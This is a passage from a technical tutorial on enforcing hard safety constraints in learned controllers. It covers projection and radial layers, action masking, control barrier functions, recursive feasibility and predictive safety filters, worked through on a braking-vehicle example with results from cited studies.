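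Applying this to the example requires a bounded safe set, so suppose that each component must also be at least −2. The set is then a triangle with corners at (−2, −2), (−2, 2) and (3.33, −2). At (0.4, 0.2), the value rises fastest in the direction (−1.2, −1.6), and the corner farthest in that direction is (−2, −2). With α = 0.1, the reference action is (0.16, −0.02). The network now gets a signal to move its proposal from (1, 1) toward the reference action, whereas the layer's derivative gave it none.

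Lin and colleagues prove that, when there are finitely many states and the policy stores a separate action for each, the method converges to a stationary point, where no small permitted change improves the policy. The proof does not extend to neural networks. Training requires a projection and a second optimization for every sampled state. The finished controller still needs its projection layer, because the network only learns to imitate permitted actions.

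They compared the method with three others, all based on the learning algorithm DDPG, a predecessor of TD3. One was OptLayer, the differentiable projection described earlier. The table gives average returns over five training runs; higher is better.

| Task | Frank–Wolfe | OptLayer | Projection only | Projection and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| distribute 150 bikes among 5 stations | −15,132 | −16,686 | −16,123 | −16,123 |
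| route traffic in a communication network | 13,771 | 1,668 | 1,514 | 9,010 |
| move a two-joint arm with limited torque | −4.8 | −7.3 | −11.2 | −8.7 |
| run with limited total power | 6,513 | 1,399 | 2,747 | 3,065 |

The bike task gives the most direct evidence of a vanishing gradient. With OptLayer, the gradient was never zero at the layer's output but was close to zero at its input for most of training, and the policy hardly improved. On the running task, the Frank–Wolfe policy proposed actions that exceeded the power limit in only 3% of steps, compared with more than 75% for three standard algorithms that corrected their actions afterwards.

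The two projection baselines are weaker than the setup Markgraf and colleagues tested, which treats the layer as part of the environment. The baselines' critics learned from executed actions, but training used their gradients at the policy's proposed actions. Most of these were outside the safe set, where the critics had no data. The results are therefore stronger evidence against this mismatch than against treating the layer as part of the environment.

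### Scaling the proposal toward an interior point

Layers can also reach the safe set without looking for the nearest point. A *radial* layer needs an anchor u₀ strictly inside the set. It draws a straight line from the anchor to the proposal and, if the proposal is outside, moves it back along that line to the boundary. The *gauge* γ of a proposal is its distance from the anchor divided by the distance from the anchor to the boundary in the same direction. For linear constraints aᵢ·u ≤ bᵢ, this is the largest of the ratios

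aᵢ·(u_prop − u₀)/(bᵢ − aᵢ·u₀),

or zero if none is positive, and the layer outputs

u = u₀ + (u_prop − u₀)/max(1, γ).

With the constraint 3u₁ + 4u₂ ≤ 2 and the anchor (0, 0), the proposal (1, 1) has a gauge of 7/2 = 3.5, so the output is (0.286, 0.286). This output is farther from the proposal than the projection (0.4, 0.2), but computing the output takes only a few multiplications and one comparison per constraint.

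The radial map still aliases proposals, giving the same output to those on the same ray from the anchor, such as (1, 1), (2, 2) and (10, 10). Like projection, it also removes the component of the loss gradient parallel to g, because as long as the output stays on a flat boundary, no small change to the proposal can move it inward. The rest of the gradient shrinks as the proposal gets farther from the anchor, and at (10, 10) it is a tenth as large as at (1, 1).

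Tordesillas, Klemm and colleagues (2023), in *RAYEN*, extend the radial map to a wide range of convex sets. The network outputs a step v from the anchor z₀, and the layer shortens the step if necessary:

z = z₀ + min(1/κ, ‖v‖) · v/‖v‖.

Here 1/κ is the distance from the anchor to the boundary in the direction of v. The layer has exact expressions for κ under linear, quadratic, second-order cone and matrix-inequality constraints, so it needs no iterative search for the nearest point. Before training, a convex program finds an anchor that strictly satisfies every inequality. If there are equality constraints, the method first rewrites the problem in coordinates that satisfy them automatically.

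Imposing 1,000 quadratic constraints on a 1,000-dimensional output added only 8 milliseconds of computation. Tordesillas and colleagues also used the layer to enforce torque limits on a real four-legged robot. The method works well with fixed limits because it can compute the anchor in advance. If the safe action set changes at every time step, the method needs a new anchor each time. When the set shrinks to a single action, as it does for the vehicle at 25 metres, no anchor can have slack on every side.

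When the step v ends outside the set, RAYEN's output depends only on v's direction. The gradient can therefore change the direction of v, but it cannot shorten v unless v ends inside the set. Tordesillas and colleagues show that random steps produce outputs concentrated on the boundary, which is another sign of aliasing, where different steps give the same output.

### A radial map that keeps every direction

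Schneider and Kuhn (2026), in *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning*, remove the aliasing by never placing the output on the boundary. If q is the output of the ordinary radial map, their layer returns

u = u₀ + r(‖u_prop − u₀‖²)(q − u₀).

The function r starts above zero and rises toward 1 without reaching it. One choice is r(ρ) = ε + (1 − ε)ρ/(ρ + λ). With ε = 0.1, λ = 1 and the anchor at (0, 0), the proposal (1, 1) gives r = 0.7 and an output of (0.2, 0.2). A proposal farther along the same ray gives an output slightly closer to the boundary, so no two proposals share an output.

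Schneider and Kuhn prove that the Jacobian is invertible wherever it exists, so the layer never turns a nonzero gradient into zero. When the best action is (−0.2, −0.6), the gradient at the proposal (1, 1) is about (0.09, 0.18). Gradient descent therefore lowers both components, which it would not do with projection or the ordinary radial map.

An invertible Jacobian can still be very small. At (10, 10), moving the proposal along its ray changes the output about 450 times less than at (1, 1), so a network with extreme proposals may learn very slowly. The layer's output also only approaches the boundary as the proposal moves infinitely far from the anchor. With the same r, a network whose proposals stay within 10 units of the anchor falls short by at least 0.9% of the distance from the anchor to the boundary. This shortfall is small for most tasks, but when a task requires maximum braking,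 the policy can only get close to it.

The layer also changes proposals that were already permitted, as tanh does, so Schneider and Kuhn intend it to be trained together with the network and advise against adding it to one that is already trained. Like RAYEN, it needs an anchor point inside the permitted set, and an anchor close to the boundary makes the map badly scaled. The ray calculation has a closed form for flat-sided sets and balls, but requires a one-dimensional search for other convex sets.

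The soft-radial layer was tested on two planning problems, neither of which involved robots or reinforcement learning. In the first, a network divided money among 11 assets, with at most 25% in each. The soft-radial layer's average Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk, was 0.70, compared with 0.60 for RAYEN and 0.44 for nearest-point projection. In the second, a network distributed vehicles among 150 city zones. The soft-radial layer and RAYEN both served 84% of demand, and projection served 72%. RAYEN's aliasing evidently did no harm in the second problem, so an invertible Jacobian does not always justify giving up outputs on the boundary.

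### Masks that rescale the whole action range

*Continuous action masking* fits the policy's whole range of actions into the safe set, instead of correcting only the unsafe ones. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (2024) develops three such masks for convex sets and derives how each affects PPO's gradient.

A *ray mask* shrinks the full action range toward a centre c of the safe set. If d_safe and d_all are the distances from c to the edges of the safe set and of the full range, measured in the direction of the proposal, the executed action is

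u = c + (d_safe/d_all)(u_prop − c).

For the vehicle at 26 metres, the full range is −2 to 2, the safe set is −2 to 0 and the centre is −1. Above the centre, the mask maps an interval of length 3 onto one of length 1, so a proposal of 1.5 becomes −0.17 and a proposal of 0 becomes −0.67. Different proposals within the full range always produce different actions, and the gradient passes through the mask, scaled here by the slope of one third. A stochastic policy does not need this slope, because its training can use the probability of the original proposal. The mask needs a centre and two boundary distances in every state.

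A *generator mask* requires the safe set to be a *zonotope*, a shape that consists of all the points

u = c + Gβ, with every entry of β between −1 and 1.

For some safe sets, such as parallelograms and boxes, the network chooses a vector β and the mask computes the action from it. The derivative of the action with respect to β is the matrix G for every β, so distance from the safe set does not weaken the gradient. If G has more columns than the action has components, several values of β can give the same action, but the policy can still move in any direction inside the set. The network must keep β within its limits, and using a tanh to do this makes the gradient small near those limits.

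A *distributional mask* leaves the actions alone and changes their probabilities. It sets the probability density of every unsafe action to zero and divides the rest by P_safe, the probability that the original policy would have chosen a safe action. The gradient of an action's log-probability becomes

∇log π(u | x) − ∇log P_safe(x).

The second term corrects for the change in P_safe as the policy learns. Computing it requires integrating the policy's density over the safe set, which is hard when the action has many components.

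On four benchmarks, the generator and ray masks performed best, while the distributional mask was slower and did worse. *Excluding the Irrelevant* finds the generator mask straightforward to implement when the policy follows a normal distribution and the safe set is a zonotope whose matrix G keeps the same dimensions in every state. Otherwise, it recommends the ray mask.

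## Keeping the system safe over time with control barrier functions

Every layer described so far requires a definition of which actions are safe in the current state, and a definition that checks only the next state can detect danger too late. For example, when the vehicle is 3 metres from the wall and moving at 4 m/s, a one-step check permits even full acceleration, although the vehicle needs 4 metres to stop.

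The layer therefore has to keep the vehicle inside a control-invariant set, here d ≥ v²/4. The formal definition of such sets in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) also requires the controller that keeps the state in the set to be *locally Lipschitz*, which rules out sudden jumps in the action as the state changes. A *control barrier function* (CBF) turns the requirement to stay in such a set into a limit on the current action.

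### The barrier condition and its proof

Let h be a smooth function of the state that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. Requiring that h never decrease would keep the state in the safe set, but it would be far too strict. For example, a vehicle heading toward a wall would have to brake fully at any distance, because moving closer always reduces the safety margin.

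The rule only has to be that strict at the boundary. As Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, recount, Nagumo proved in the 1940s that trajectories starting in a set stay there exactly when h does not decrease on its boundary, provided that the slope of h is not zero there. The modern barrier condition lets h fall inside the set, but more and more slowly as it nears zero:

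ḣ ≥ −γh.

Here ḣ is the rate of change of h, and γ is a positive constant. The function h is a control barrier function if every relevant state has at least one available action that satisfies this condition. The general definition replaces γh with α(h), where α is any increasing function with α(0) = 0.

The proof for a constant γ takes two lines. If the condition holds at all times, then

d/dt (e^{γt}h) = e^{γt}(ḣ + γh) ≥ 0,

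so e^{γt}h never decreases, and therefore

h(t) ≥ h(0)e^{−γt}.

If h is nonnegative at the start, it stays nonnegative forever.

The same inequality applies if noise or a modelling error pushes the state out of the set. Then h(0) is negative, and the shortfall has to shrink at least exponentially, which Ames and colleagues regard as a practical advantage. However, the machine may not be able to act strongly enough to satisfy the inequality outside the set.

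Ames and colleagues also show, conversely, that if some controller can keep the state in a closed and bounded set described by a suitable h, then h satisfies the barrier condition on that set for some choice of α. Barrier functions can therefore describe any such invariant set, although a particular α may forbid many safe actions.

### The calculation for the vehicle

The vehicle can brake at 2 m/s², so a suitable function is

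h = d − v²/(2·2) = d − v²/4,

the distance that would remain after full braking. The distance d falls at rate v, and the speed v changes at rate u, so

ḣ = −v − (v/2)u.

At 6 metres and 4 m/s, h is 6 − 4 = 2. With γ = 1, the condition is −4 − 2u ≥ −2, which gives u ≤ −1, so the layer must command braking of at least 1 m/s².

If the network keeps commanding acceleration, the layer applies just enough braking to make h fall as 2e^{−t}. After one second, the vehicle is 2.6 metres from the wall, moving at 2.7 m/s and braking at about 1.5 m/s². The braking peaks at about 1.6 m/s² and then eases as the vehicle creeps toward the wall without reaching it.

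While the vehicle is moving toward the wall, the condition is

u ≤ 2γh/v − 2.

Inside the safe set, h is at least zero, so the condition never requires more than the 2 m/s² of braking that the brakes can deliver. Outside the set, it requires more. For example, at 3 metres and 4 m/s, h is −1, and the condition with γ = 1 requires braking at 2.5 m/s².

The constant γ determines how early the layer intervenes. When the vehicle is 6 metres from the wall and moving at 4 m/s, the layer requires braking of at least 1.5 m/s² with γ = 0.5, allows coasting with γ = 2, and allows full acceleration with γ = 4. All these values protect the same set if the layer corrects the action continuously. A real controller holds each action for a short time, so a large γ leaves less room for the vehicle's motion between corrections. A small γ is more cautious than necessary, since even after a tenth of a second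 of full acceleration from this state, the vehicle would be 5.6 metres from the wall and need only 4.4 metres to stop.

### Why the layer is a quadratic program

Many machines are *control-affine*, which means that their dynamics have the form

ẋ = a(x) + B(x)u.

The state can enter in any way, but the action enters linearly, as motor torques do in standard models of a robot arm. By the chain rule, the barrier condition becomes

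−(Bᵀ∇h)·u ≤ ∇h·a + γh,

where ∇h lists the derivatives of h with respect to the state variables. Once the sensors have supplied the state, everything except u is a known number, so this is one linear inequality on the action. Finding the nearest permitted action is then a quadratic program. With a single barrier and no limits on the action, the projection formula from earlier solves it directly.

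In the example, the inequality is 2u ≤ −2. If the network proposes 1.5, the excess is 5 and the multiplier is 5/2² = 1.25, so the output is 1.5 − 1.25 × 2 = −1.

The barrier condition also lets the layer solve a convex problem at every moment, even when the set of safe states is nonconvex. Near a round obstacle, for example, the permitted actions in each state lie on one side of a flat boundary. The chosen actions may still take the system on a poor route around the obstacle.

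The quadratic program can also include the task. Ames and colleagues add a second inequality that drives the system toward its goal, and give only that inequality a slack variable. They demonstrate adaptive cruise control on small wheeled robots, using h = D − τv, where D is the gap to the robot ahead and τ is the minimum time gap. When the two aims conflict, the robot gives up its target speed to keep the gap.

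Singletary and colleagues tested a barrier-based filter on a modified F-16 fighter jet in 14 scenarios over five flights. The filter kept the aircraft within limits on g-force, altitude and position, even when the pilot tried to break them. It blends the pilot's command with a backup manoeuvre instead of solving a quadratic program, because computing the derivatives of h would have been too slow with the aircraft model. A human pilot flew the tests, but the filter could treat commands from a neural network in the same way.

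### Constraints that the action affects only later

The function d − v²/4 works because it includes the speed, which the action changes directly. If a designer instead took b = d from the rule d ≥ 0, the rate of change of b would be −v. The barrier condition would then be −v ≥ −γd, which does not contain the action u, so the layer could not enforce it by correcting u.

Xiao and Belta (2019) encounter the same problem in *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree*, with a car that has to keep a minimum distance from the car ahead. The *relative degree* of a constraint is the number of times one has to differentiate it before the action appears. It is 2 for the distance to the wall, because acceleration changes the speed and speed changes the distance. Limits on a robot's position usually have a relative degree of at least 2 if forces or torques drive the robot.

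A *high-order* barrier adds an intermediate function. For the vehicle, let

ψ₁ = ḃ + k₁b = k₁d − v.

As long as ψ₁ stays nonnegative, b satisfies the ordinary barrier condition with γ = k₁. The derivative of ψ₁ does contain the action, so the layer can impose ψ̇₁ + k₂ψ₁ ≥ 0, which works out to

u ≤ k₁k₂d − (k₁ + k₂)v.

The proof applies the earlier argument twice. The condition on u keeps ψ₁ nonnegative, which keeps b nonnegative. Both functions have to be nonnegative at the start, so the vehicle must begin with d ≥ 0 and v ≤ k₁d. If the vehicle begins at the wall and is moving toward it, no choice of k₁ satisfies the second inequality. For a constraint of relative degree m, the designer builds a chain of m conditions in the same way.

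With constant rates such as k₁ and k₂, this construction is called an *exponential* control barrier function. Ames and colleagues describe using it to make a simulated two-legged robot place its feet on stepping stones. Xiao and Belta generalize it to other increasing functions, such as squares and square roots, and find that the choice of function strongly affects how a car with cruise control behaves.

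The construction does not account for how hard the vehicle can brake. Suppose that k₁ = k₂ = 1.

| Distance and speed | Distance needed to stop | Limit from the high-order barrier |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m, 4 m/s | 4 m | u ≤ −2 |
| 7 m, 5 m/s | 6.25 m | u ≤ −3, beyond the brakes |
| 100 m, 25 m/s | 156 m | u ≤ 50, so any action |

In the second row, the vehicle can still stop in time, but no available action meets the condition. In the third row, a crash is already unavoidable, and the condition permits full acceleration. The theorem assumes that a suitable action always exists. Finding functions that satisfy this assumption under actuator limits is a separate and harder problem.

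The action's influence can also vanish in particular states. *A model-free approach to control barrier functions for higher-order systems* (2026) gives an example in which the coefficient of the action in the second derivative is −z₁, where z₁ is a state variable. When z₁ = 0, the action does not affect the second derivative, and the paper shows that no other choice of barrier function restores the required relative degree.

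### Barriers with an uncertain model

The barrier condition predicts how an action will change h, so it needs a model of the dynamics. Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions*, start with a rough model and learn its error during training. They use a discrete-time version of the condition,

h(x′) ≥ (1 − η)h(x),

which lets each step use up at most a fraction η of the remaining margin.

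A *Gaussian process*, a statistical method that also estimates its own uncertainty, predicts the model's error in each state as a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The layer has to satisfy the condition for every error within k standard deviations of the mean. If h = p·x + q and x̂ is the next state according to the rough model, the constraint is

p·(x̂ + μ) − k|p|·σ + q ≥ (1 − η)h(x) − ε.

The slack variable ε keeps the quadratic program solvable, with a penalty of up to 10¹² per unit of slack. If ε is always zero, the state stays in the safe set with the stated probability. If ε is at most ε_max, including in states just outside the safe set, the guarantee covers the slightly larger set h ≥ −ε_max/η. The proof requires the error estimate to hold in every state the system visits, but the paper's example value, k = 2, gives 95% confidence only for a single state.

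Cheng and colleagues also train a second network to reproduce the layer's past corrections and add its output to the policy's proposal. Each new policy then starts from the actions that the system executed, so the layer has less and less to correct.

In the first experiment, a simulated pendulum had to stay within 1 radian of upright, and the rough model's values for its mass and length were both 40% too high. The pendulum never left this range during training with either the TRPO or DDPG learning algorithm. Without the barrier, it left the range by a wide margin with both algorithms. By the end of training, the layer made no corrections in a representative run.

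In the second experiment, the policy drove the fourth of five cars in a line and had to keep gaps of at least 2 metres. No run with the barrier violated this limit, while almost all runs without it had collisions, even late in training. With the barrier, DDPG kept its distance even though it never learned to drive efficiently in this task, so safety did not depend on successful learning. The barrier does need a valid h, which Cheng and colleagues assume the designer already has.

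He, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints*, remove the model from the running controller altogether. They learn a function Q(x, u) that is zero or negative only when the action u leads to another safe state. In one version, reinforcement learning fits Q to recorded transitions using the equation

Q(x, u) = max{c(x), min over u′ of Q(x′, u′)},

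where c is positive in forbidden states. Q then estimates the worst violation that lies ahead if all later actions are as safe as possible. The controller can check an action without predicting its result, but the constraint is generally no longer linear in the action. This version has no formal guarantee, because the learning error may be arbitrarily large. A second version learns from a controller already known to be safe and has a guarantee if the error stays below a known bound.

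### BarrierNet: training the barrier's caution

A fixed γ may be too cautious on an open road and suitable near a junction. Xiao, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *BarrierNet*, let the network choose it. The earlier layers read an observation z, such as the position and speed of an obstacle, and output both a proposed action and positive multipliers pᵢ(z). In the high-order chain, each step becomes

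ψᵢ = ψ̇ᵢ₋₁ + pᵢ(z)αᵢ(ψᵢ₋₁).

The last layer solves the resulting quadratic program. During training, backpropagation differentiates the solution using the KKT conditions, as in OptNet, and the whole network learns to imitate a reference controller.

For the vehicle with the barrier h = d − v²/4, the layer's limit becomes u ≤ 2ph/v − 2. Training can make the vehicle brake earlier or later by changing p, but every positive p keeps the vehicle in the same safe set. Xiao and colleagues use the term "soft constraints" because the multipliers are adjustable, but the constraint is still hard in the sense used here.

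Training can also get around action aliasing by adjusting the multipliers. When the limit is active, the proposed acceleration gets no gradient, but the output still changes with p at a rate of 2h/v, which is 1 at 6 metres and 4 m/s. If the vehicle brakes too late, the network can learn to lower p.

High-order barriers need more care because the first multiplier, p₁, helps define the safe set. For the vehicle at 6 metres and 4 m/s, ψ₁ = p₁d − v equals 2 when p₁ is 1. If p₁ suddenly fell to 0.5, ψ₁ would be −1 and the proof would no longer apply. Xiao and colleagues require the multipliers to vary continuously, with a bounded rate of change. A complete proof must also account for how that change affects ψ₁.

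BarrierNet demonstrates its method on traffic merging and on robot navigation in two and three dimensions. These problems have few state variables compared with controlling a large group of robots.

### Barrier layers for hundreds of controls

Training with a barrier layer requires solving for a correction and computing its gradient at every time step of every simulated run. *End-to-End Learning of Safe Optimal Feedback Control in High Dimensions* (Li, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier systems of this kind typically had at most 16 state variables. Li, Kan and colleagues trained a central controller for up to 100 simulated quadcopters, with 1,200 state variables and 400 controls in total. Each run had 50 time steps and each training batch had 32 runs, so one update required at least 1,600 corrections.

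Like Πnet, their layer uses operator splitting to project onto the constraints Au ≤ b. If T is one round of the solver, y its working point and θ the network's weights, the converged solution satisfies y = T(y, θ). Implicit differentiation gives

dy/dθ = (I − M)⁻¹ ∂T/∂θ, with M = ∂T/∂y.

Computing the exact gradient through the solver requires solving a large linear system at each time step. This system involves the inverse of I − M, where M is the Jacobian of one solver iteration. The inverse equals the infinite sum I + M + M² + …, and *Jacobian-free backpropagation* keeps only the first term, I. The software runs the solver to convergence without tracking gradients, then runs one more iteration with tracking on. The approximation affects only the training updates, since the corrected action still comes from the full solver.

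Li and colleagues prove that an idealized continuous form of this training approaches a stationary point under several conditions, including that the rows of A are linearly independent. Their tests with vehicles on a plane cannot meet that condition because each vehicle has two controls and three obstacle constraints, so the proof does not cover those tests and the evidence there is experimental.

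The table compares the method with unrolling the solver and with cvxpylayers. In each pair, the first number mainly measures control effort and the second the final distance from the targets. Lower is better for both.

| Task | States, controls | Jacobian-free | Unrolled | cvxpylayers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 robots that set their own velocity | 150, 150 | 82.3, 0.75 | 117.7, 15.0 | 75.9, 0.13 |
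| 6 vehicles on a plane | 24, 12 | 5.2, 0.013 | 5.9, 0.11 | 5.5, 0.0006 |
| 30 quadcopters | 360, 120 | 172, 0.18 | 174, 0.89 | failed |
| 100 quadcopters | 1,200, 400 | 795, 1.66 | failed | failed |

The Jacobian-free method's main advantage is that it scales to larger problems. On the smaller tasks, cvxpylayers brought the robots closer to their targets. With 30 quadcopters, however, the Jacobian-free method used at most 235 megabytes of graphics memory, compared with 2,240 for cvxpylayers and 4,028 for unrolling. With 100 quadcopters, the Jacobian-free method used 2 gigabytes, while the other two exceeded a 16-gigabyte limit.

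The barrier values stayed positive throughout the reported test runs. The constraints cover the distance between each vehicle and the obstacles, but not the distances between vehicles. The solver stops at a finite tolerance, so in practice the guarantee depends on the solver's remaining error.

The formula for h also affects the computation. To represent a square obstacle, Li and colleagues tried raising coordinate distances to a power p, which gives a rounded square whose corners sharpen as p grows. Large values of p made training slow and unstable, and a smoothed maximum of the two coordinate distances worked better.

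### Robots that stay safe but get stuck

A robot can satisfy the barrier condition forever without reaching its goal. Suppose that a robot on a plane sets its own velocity and has its goal at (0, 0), with a round obstacle of radius 1 centred at (2, 0). The policy proposes the velocity (−x₁, −x₂), straight toward the goal, and the barrier is

h = (x₁ − 2)² + x₂² − 1.

At (3, 0), directly behind the obstacle, the policy outputs the velocity (−3, 0). The barrier condition forbids leftward movement there, so the nearest permitted velocity is (0, 0) and the robot stops. Such a resting point is called an *equilibrium*. This one is unstable because even a tiny sideways push makes the robot slide around the obstacle and continue to the goal.

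Now suppose that the policy corrects the second coordinate four times as strongly and proposes (−x₁, −4x₂). Without the obstacle, this policy also reaches the goal from everywhere. At an angle φ around the obstacle from (3, 0), the corrected velocity along the boundary is

(2 − 3 cos φ) sin φ,

compared with 2 sin φ for the first policy. For angles up to about 48 degrees on either side, the new velocity points back toward (3, 0). The equilibrium has become stable, and robots that reach this part of the boundary stay there.

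*Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that stable equilibria of this kind can occur for a large class of policies and filter settings, even when the safe set is convex. A filter can also produce unbounded trajectories and *limit cycles*, in which the system repeats the same loop forever. The policy may have none of these problems without the filter.

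*Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) trains the policy and filter together to remove stable unwanted equilibria. The policies have the form u = −Kx, and training adjusts the matrix K, the rate constant γ and the weights that define the nearest action, but leaves the safe set unchanged. Training simulates the filtered system from 512 starting points at a time and penalizes the squared distance from the goal, along the way and at the end. A trajectory that gets stuck receives a large penalty, so gradient descent changes the parameters that trapped it.

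Each update also solves a small optimization problem that restricts K to matrices with which the policy would reach the goal without the filter. An engineer can therefore stop training at any point, and the unfiltered policy will still be stabilizing.

To avoid a larger quadratic program when there are several obstacles, the method merges their barriers into one:

h̃ = −(1/β) log Σⱼ exp(−βhⱼ).

This value is never greater than the smallest hⱼ, so staying in the merged set satisfies every original constraint. With M constraints, it is at most (log M)/β below the smallest hⱼ, which makes the filter slightly more cautious. With a single barrier, the corrected action has a closed form and its gradient is easy to compute.

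The method was tested on a robot that sets its own velocity on a plane:

| Safe region | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| inside a disc | two unwanted equilibria, one stable | none observed |
| outside one round obstacle | one stable equilibrium | one unstable equilibrium |
| a box with five elliptical obstacles | three stable and one unstable | only unstable ones |

After training, all the sampled trajectories stayed safe and reached the goal. With a single round obstacle, no choice of K can remove the last equilibrium, so the best possible result is for it to be unstable. The sampled trajectories do not rule out other traps. Chen and colleagues leave nonlinear systems and nonlinear policies, which include neural networks, to future work.

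## Making sure that a safe action always exists

A barrier layer can correct an action only if some available action meets the barrier condition. A controller has *recursive feasibility* if it starts in a state with a permitted action, and every permitted action leads to a state that has one too. If K(x) is the set of permitted actions in state x, the requirement is that

K(f(x, u)) is not empty for any u in K(x).

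The high-order barrier with k₁ = k₂ = 1, which ignores the limits of the brakes, lacks this property. It bounds the vehicle's acceleration by u ≤ d − 2v. When the vehicle is 8 metres from the wall and moving at 5 m/s, the bound is −2, so the layer commands full braking, the only permitted action. A tenth of a second later, the vehicle is 7.51 metres away and moving at 4.8 m/s, and the bound is −2.09. The brakes cannot deliver that, so the quadratic program has no solution, even though full braking would still stop the vehicle 1.75 metres short of the wall.

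### What a slack variable does

A slack variable s ≥ 0 ensures that the program always has a solution. The layer now solves

minimize ½(u − u_prop)² + ws subject to u ≤ d − 2v + s and −2 ≤ u ≤ 2.

The slack loosens the safety condition but not the range of u, because the brakes' maximum force is fixed. At 7.51 metres and 4.8 m/s, the smallest slack that allows a solution is 0.09. If w is at least 4, the layer brakes fully whatever the network outputs.

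The shape of the penalty matters here for the same reason as in training. At 7 metres and 4 m/s the limit is −1, which the brakes can easily meet. If the network proposes 1.5 and the penalty is quadratic, ½ws², the best slack is 2.5/(1 + w). With w = 100, the layer brakes at 0.975 instead of 1 and violates a condition it could have satisfied. A large enough linear penalty keeps the slack at zero whenever a permitted action exists.

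The safety proof holds only while the slack is zero. If the slack is positive but bounded, the layer guarantees only that the state stays within a larger set, as in the barrier layer of Cheng and colleagues. We cannot tell from positive slack alone how serious the situation is. The vehicle at 7.51 metres needs slack but stops safely. At 3 metres and 4 m/s, the barrier h = d − v²/4 with γ = 1 needs a slack of 0.5, and the vehicle hits the wall at 2 m/s. The layer commands full braking in both cases.

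### Finding conflicts in linear systems

For some systems, an engineer can find every state without a permitted action before the machine runs. Mousavi and colleagues show how to do this when the dynamics and the safety limits are linear. Each barrier condition then has the form

ℓ·u + β(x) ≥ 0,

where ℓ is fixed and β is a linear function of the state plus a constant. Conditions with parallel ℓ restrict the same combination of commands, some from below and some from above. A permitted action exists exactly when the largest lower bound does not exceed the smallest upper bound, counting the actuator limits among the bounds. If there are several independent directions, the engineer can check each one separately, provided that the actuators can vary them independently. The result is an explicit list of linear inequalities on the state, so the method needs no grid.

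One example is a mass on a line with position x₁, velocity x₂, an acceleration limit of 2 and five safety limits, one of which is x₁ + x₂ + 1 ≥ 0. At position 2 and velocity −2.8, the barrier condition for that safety limit requires an acceleration u of at least 2.6, so a relaxed program would need a slack of at least 0.6. However, accelerating at 2 would bring the mass to rest at x₁ = 0.04 without breaking any of the five safety limits.

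Mousavi and colleagues repaired the design by lowering the first-stage rate constants of two barriers to ½, which shrinks the region in which the barriers have to work. They then used a linear program to show that a permitted action exists everywhere in the smaller region if the final rate constant, shared by all five barriers, is at least 7/19 (about 0.37), and they set it to 0.4. The smaller region excludes some recoverable states, including position 2 with velocity −2.8.

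Raising the final rate constant can only loosen the conditions inside the region, but it does not resolve every conflict. The constant multiplies the remaining margin, so it has no effect where that margin is zero. If two conditions conflict there, the designer has to change the constraints or the region. For a single elliptical obstacle and unlimited actions, Mousavi and colleagues prove that the rate constant does not affect whether an action that meets the conditions always exists.

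They also applied the method to an aircraft with limits on roll rate, sideslip and sideways load. These limits give six conditions on the aileron and rudder, with only two independent directions among them. In a nonlinear simulation, the filter kept the sideways load to at most 0.00771 g, below the 0.008 g limit. A filter that covered only roll rate and sideslip let the load reach 0.00975 g. The proof applies to the linear model used in the design, so the nonlinear result is experimental evidence.

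### Computing the safe set in advance

For nonlinear machines, an engineer can run the Hamilton–Jacobi calculation mentioned earlier. Let ℓ(x) be the present safety margin, such as the distance to the wall. A discrete-time version starts with V₀ = ℓ and repeats

Vₖ₊₁(x) = min(ℓ(x), maxᵤ Vₖ(f(x, u))).

After k rounds, Vₖ(x) is the smallest margin over the next k steps if the controller acts as well as possible. The set of states where Vₖ ≥ 0 shrinks until no more states drop out. A vehicle travelling at 10 m/s, slightly less than 25 metres from the wall, takes almost 5 seconds to hit it under full braking, so the computation needs about 50 rounds to remove this state from the set.

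To allow for disturbances, the update also takes the minimum over every disturbance w in a stated range, which gives a *robust* invariant set. If the brakes might produce any deceleration from 1.5 to 2 m/s², the vehicle needs v²/3 metres to stop, which at 10 m/s is 33.3 metres instead of 25.

With 100 values per variable, the grid for V has 10,000 points for the vehicle but 10²⁰ for a quadrotor with ten state variables. At four bytes per point, the quadrotor's grid would take up 400 million terabytes. Chen, Jankovic and colleagues (2021) write in *Backup Control Barrier Functions* that the method typically cannot handle more than four state variables.

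A neural network can store an approximation instead. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, trains networks to predict how far V lies below the current margin. Because the network can only subtract from the margin, even an inaccurate one never classifies the inside of a known obstacle as safe, but it can still underestimate the correction. For the vehicle at 10 m/s, the right correction is 25 metres. A network that outputs 20 metres would accept a distance of 22 metres, from which a crash is unavoidable. Derajić replaces the grid with a tree search over extreme actions and obtains barrier functions for systems with up to 13 state variables, but calls them candidates because the sets they describe are uncertified.

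### Planning to a safe end state

A *predictive safety filter* avoids computing the whole set by looking for one safe plan at each time step. It needs only a small *terminal set* in which a known controller can keep the system safe forever. The filter chooses N actions by solving

minimize ‖u₀ − u_prop‖²

subject to the dynamics, the limits on every state and action in the plan, and the requirement that the final state x_N lies in the terminal set. It applies u₀, discards the rest and plans again. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes out this problem for linear systems, where it is a quadratic program.

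Recursive feasibility holds because the filter can always build a plan for the next step from its current one. Suppose that the filter has found a plan u₀, …, u_{N−1} and applied u₀. The remaining actions lead the system into the terminal set, and the known controller supplies one more action that keeps it there. Together, these actions form a complete plan for the next step, which the filter can use if it doesn't find a better one.

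For the vehicle, the terminal set can be every state in which it is stopped before the wall. When the vehicle is 26 metres from the wall and moving at 10 m/s, a filter that plans 6 seconds ahead changes a proposed acceleration of 1.5 m/s² to 0 and schedules full braking for the next 5 seconds. A filter that plans only 2 seconds ahead has no solution at 10 m/s, even a kilometre from the wall, because the vehicle cannot stop within 2 seconds. A larger terminal set would help, but the designer would have to verify it.

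Schoellig and colleagues describe this as shifting work from offline computation to online optimization. A barrier filter for the vehicle optimizes one number per time step, while the 6-second filter optimizes 60. With nonlinear dynamics, the problem is also nonconvex, so a solver can fail to find a plan even when one exists. In that case, the filter can fall back on the shifted plan from the previous step.

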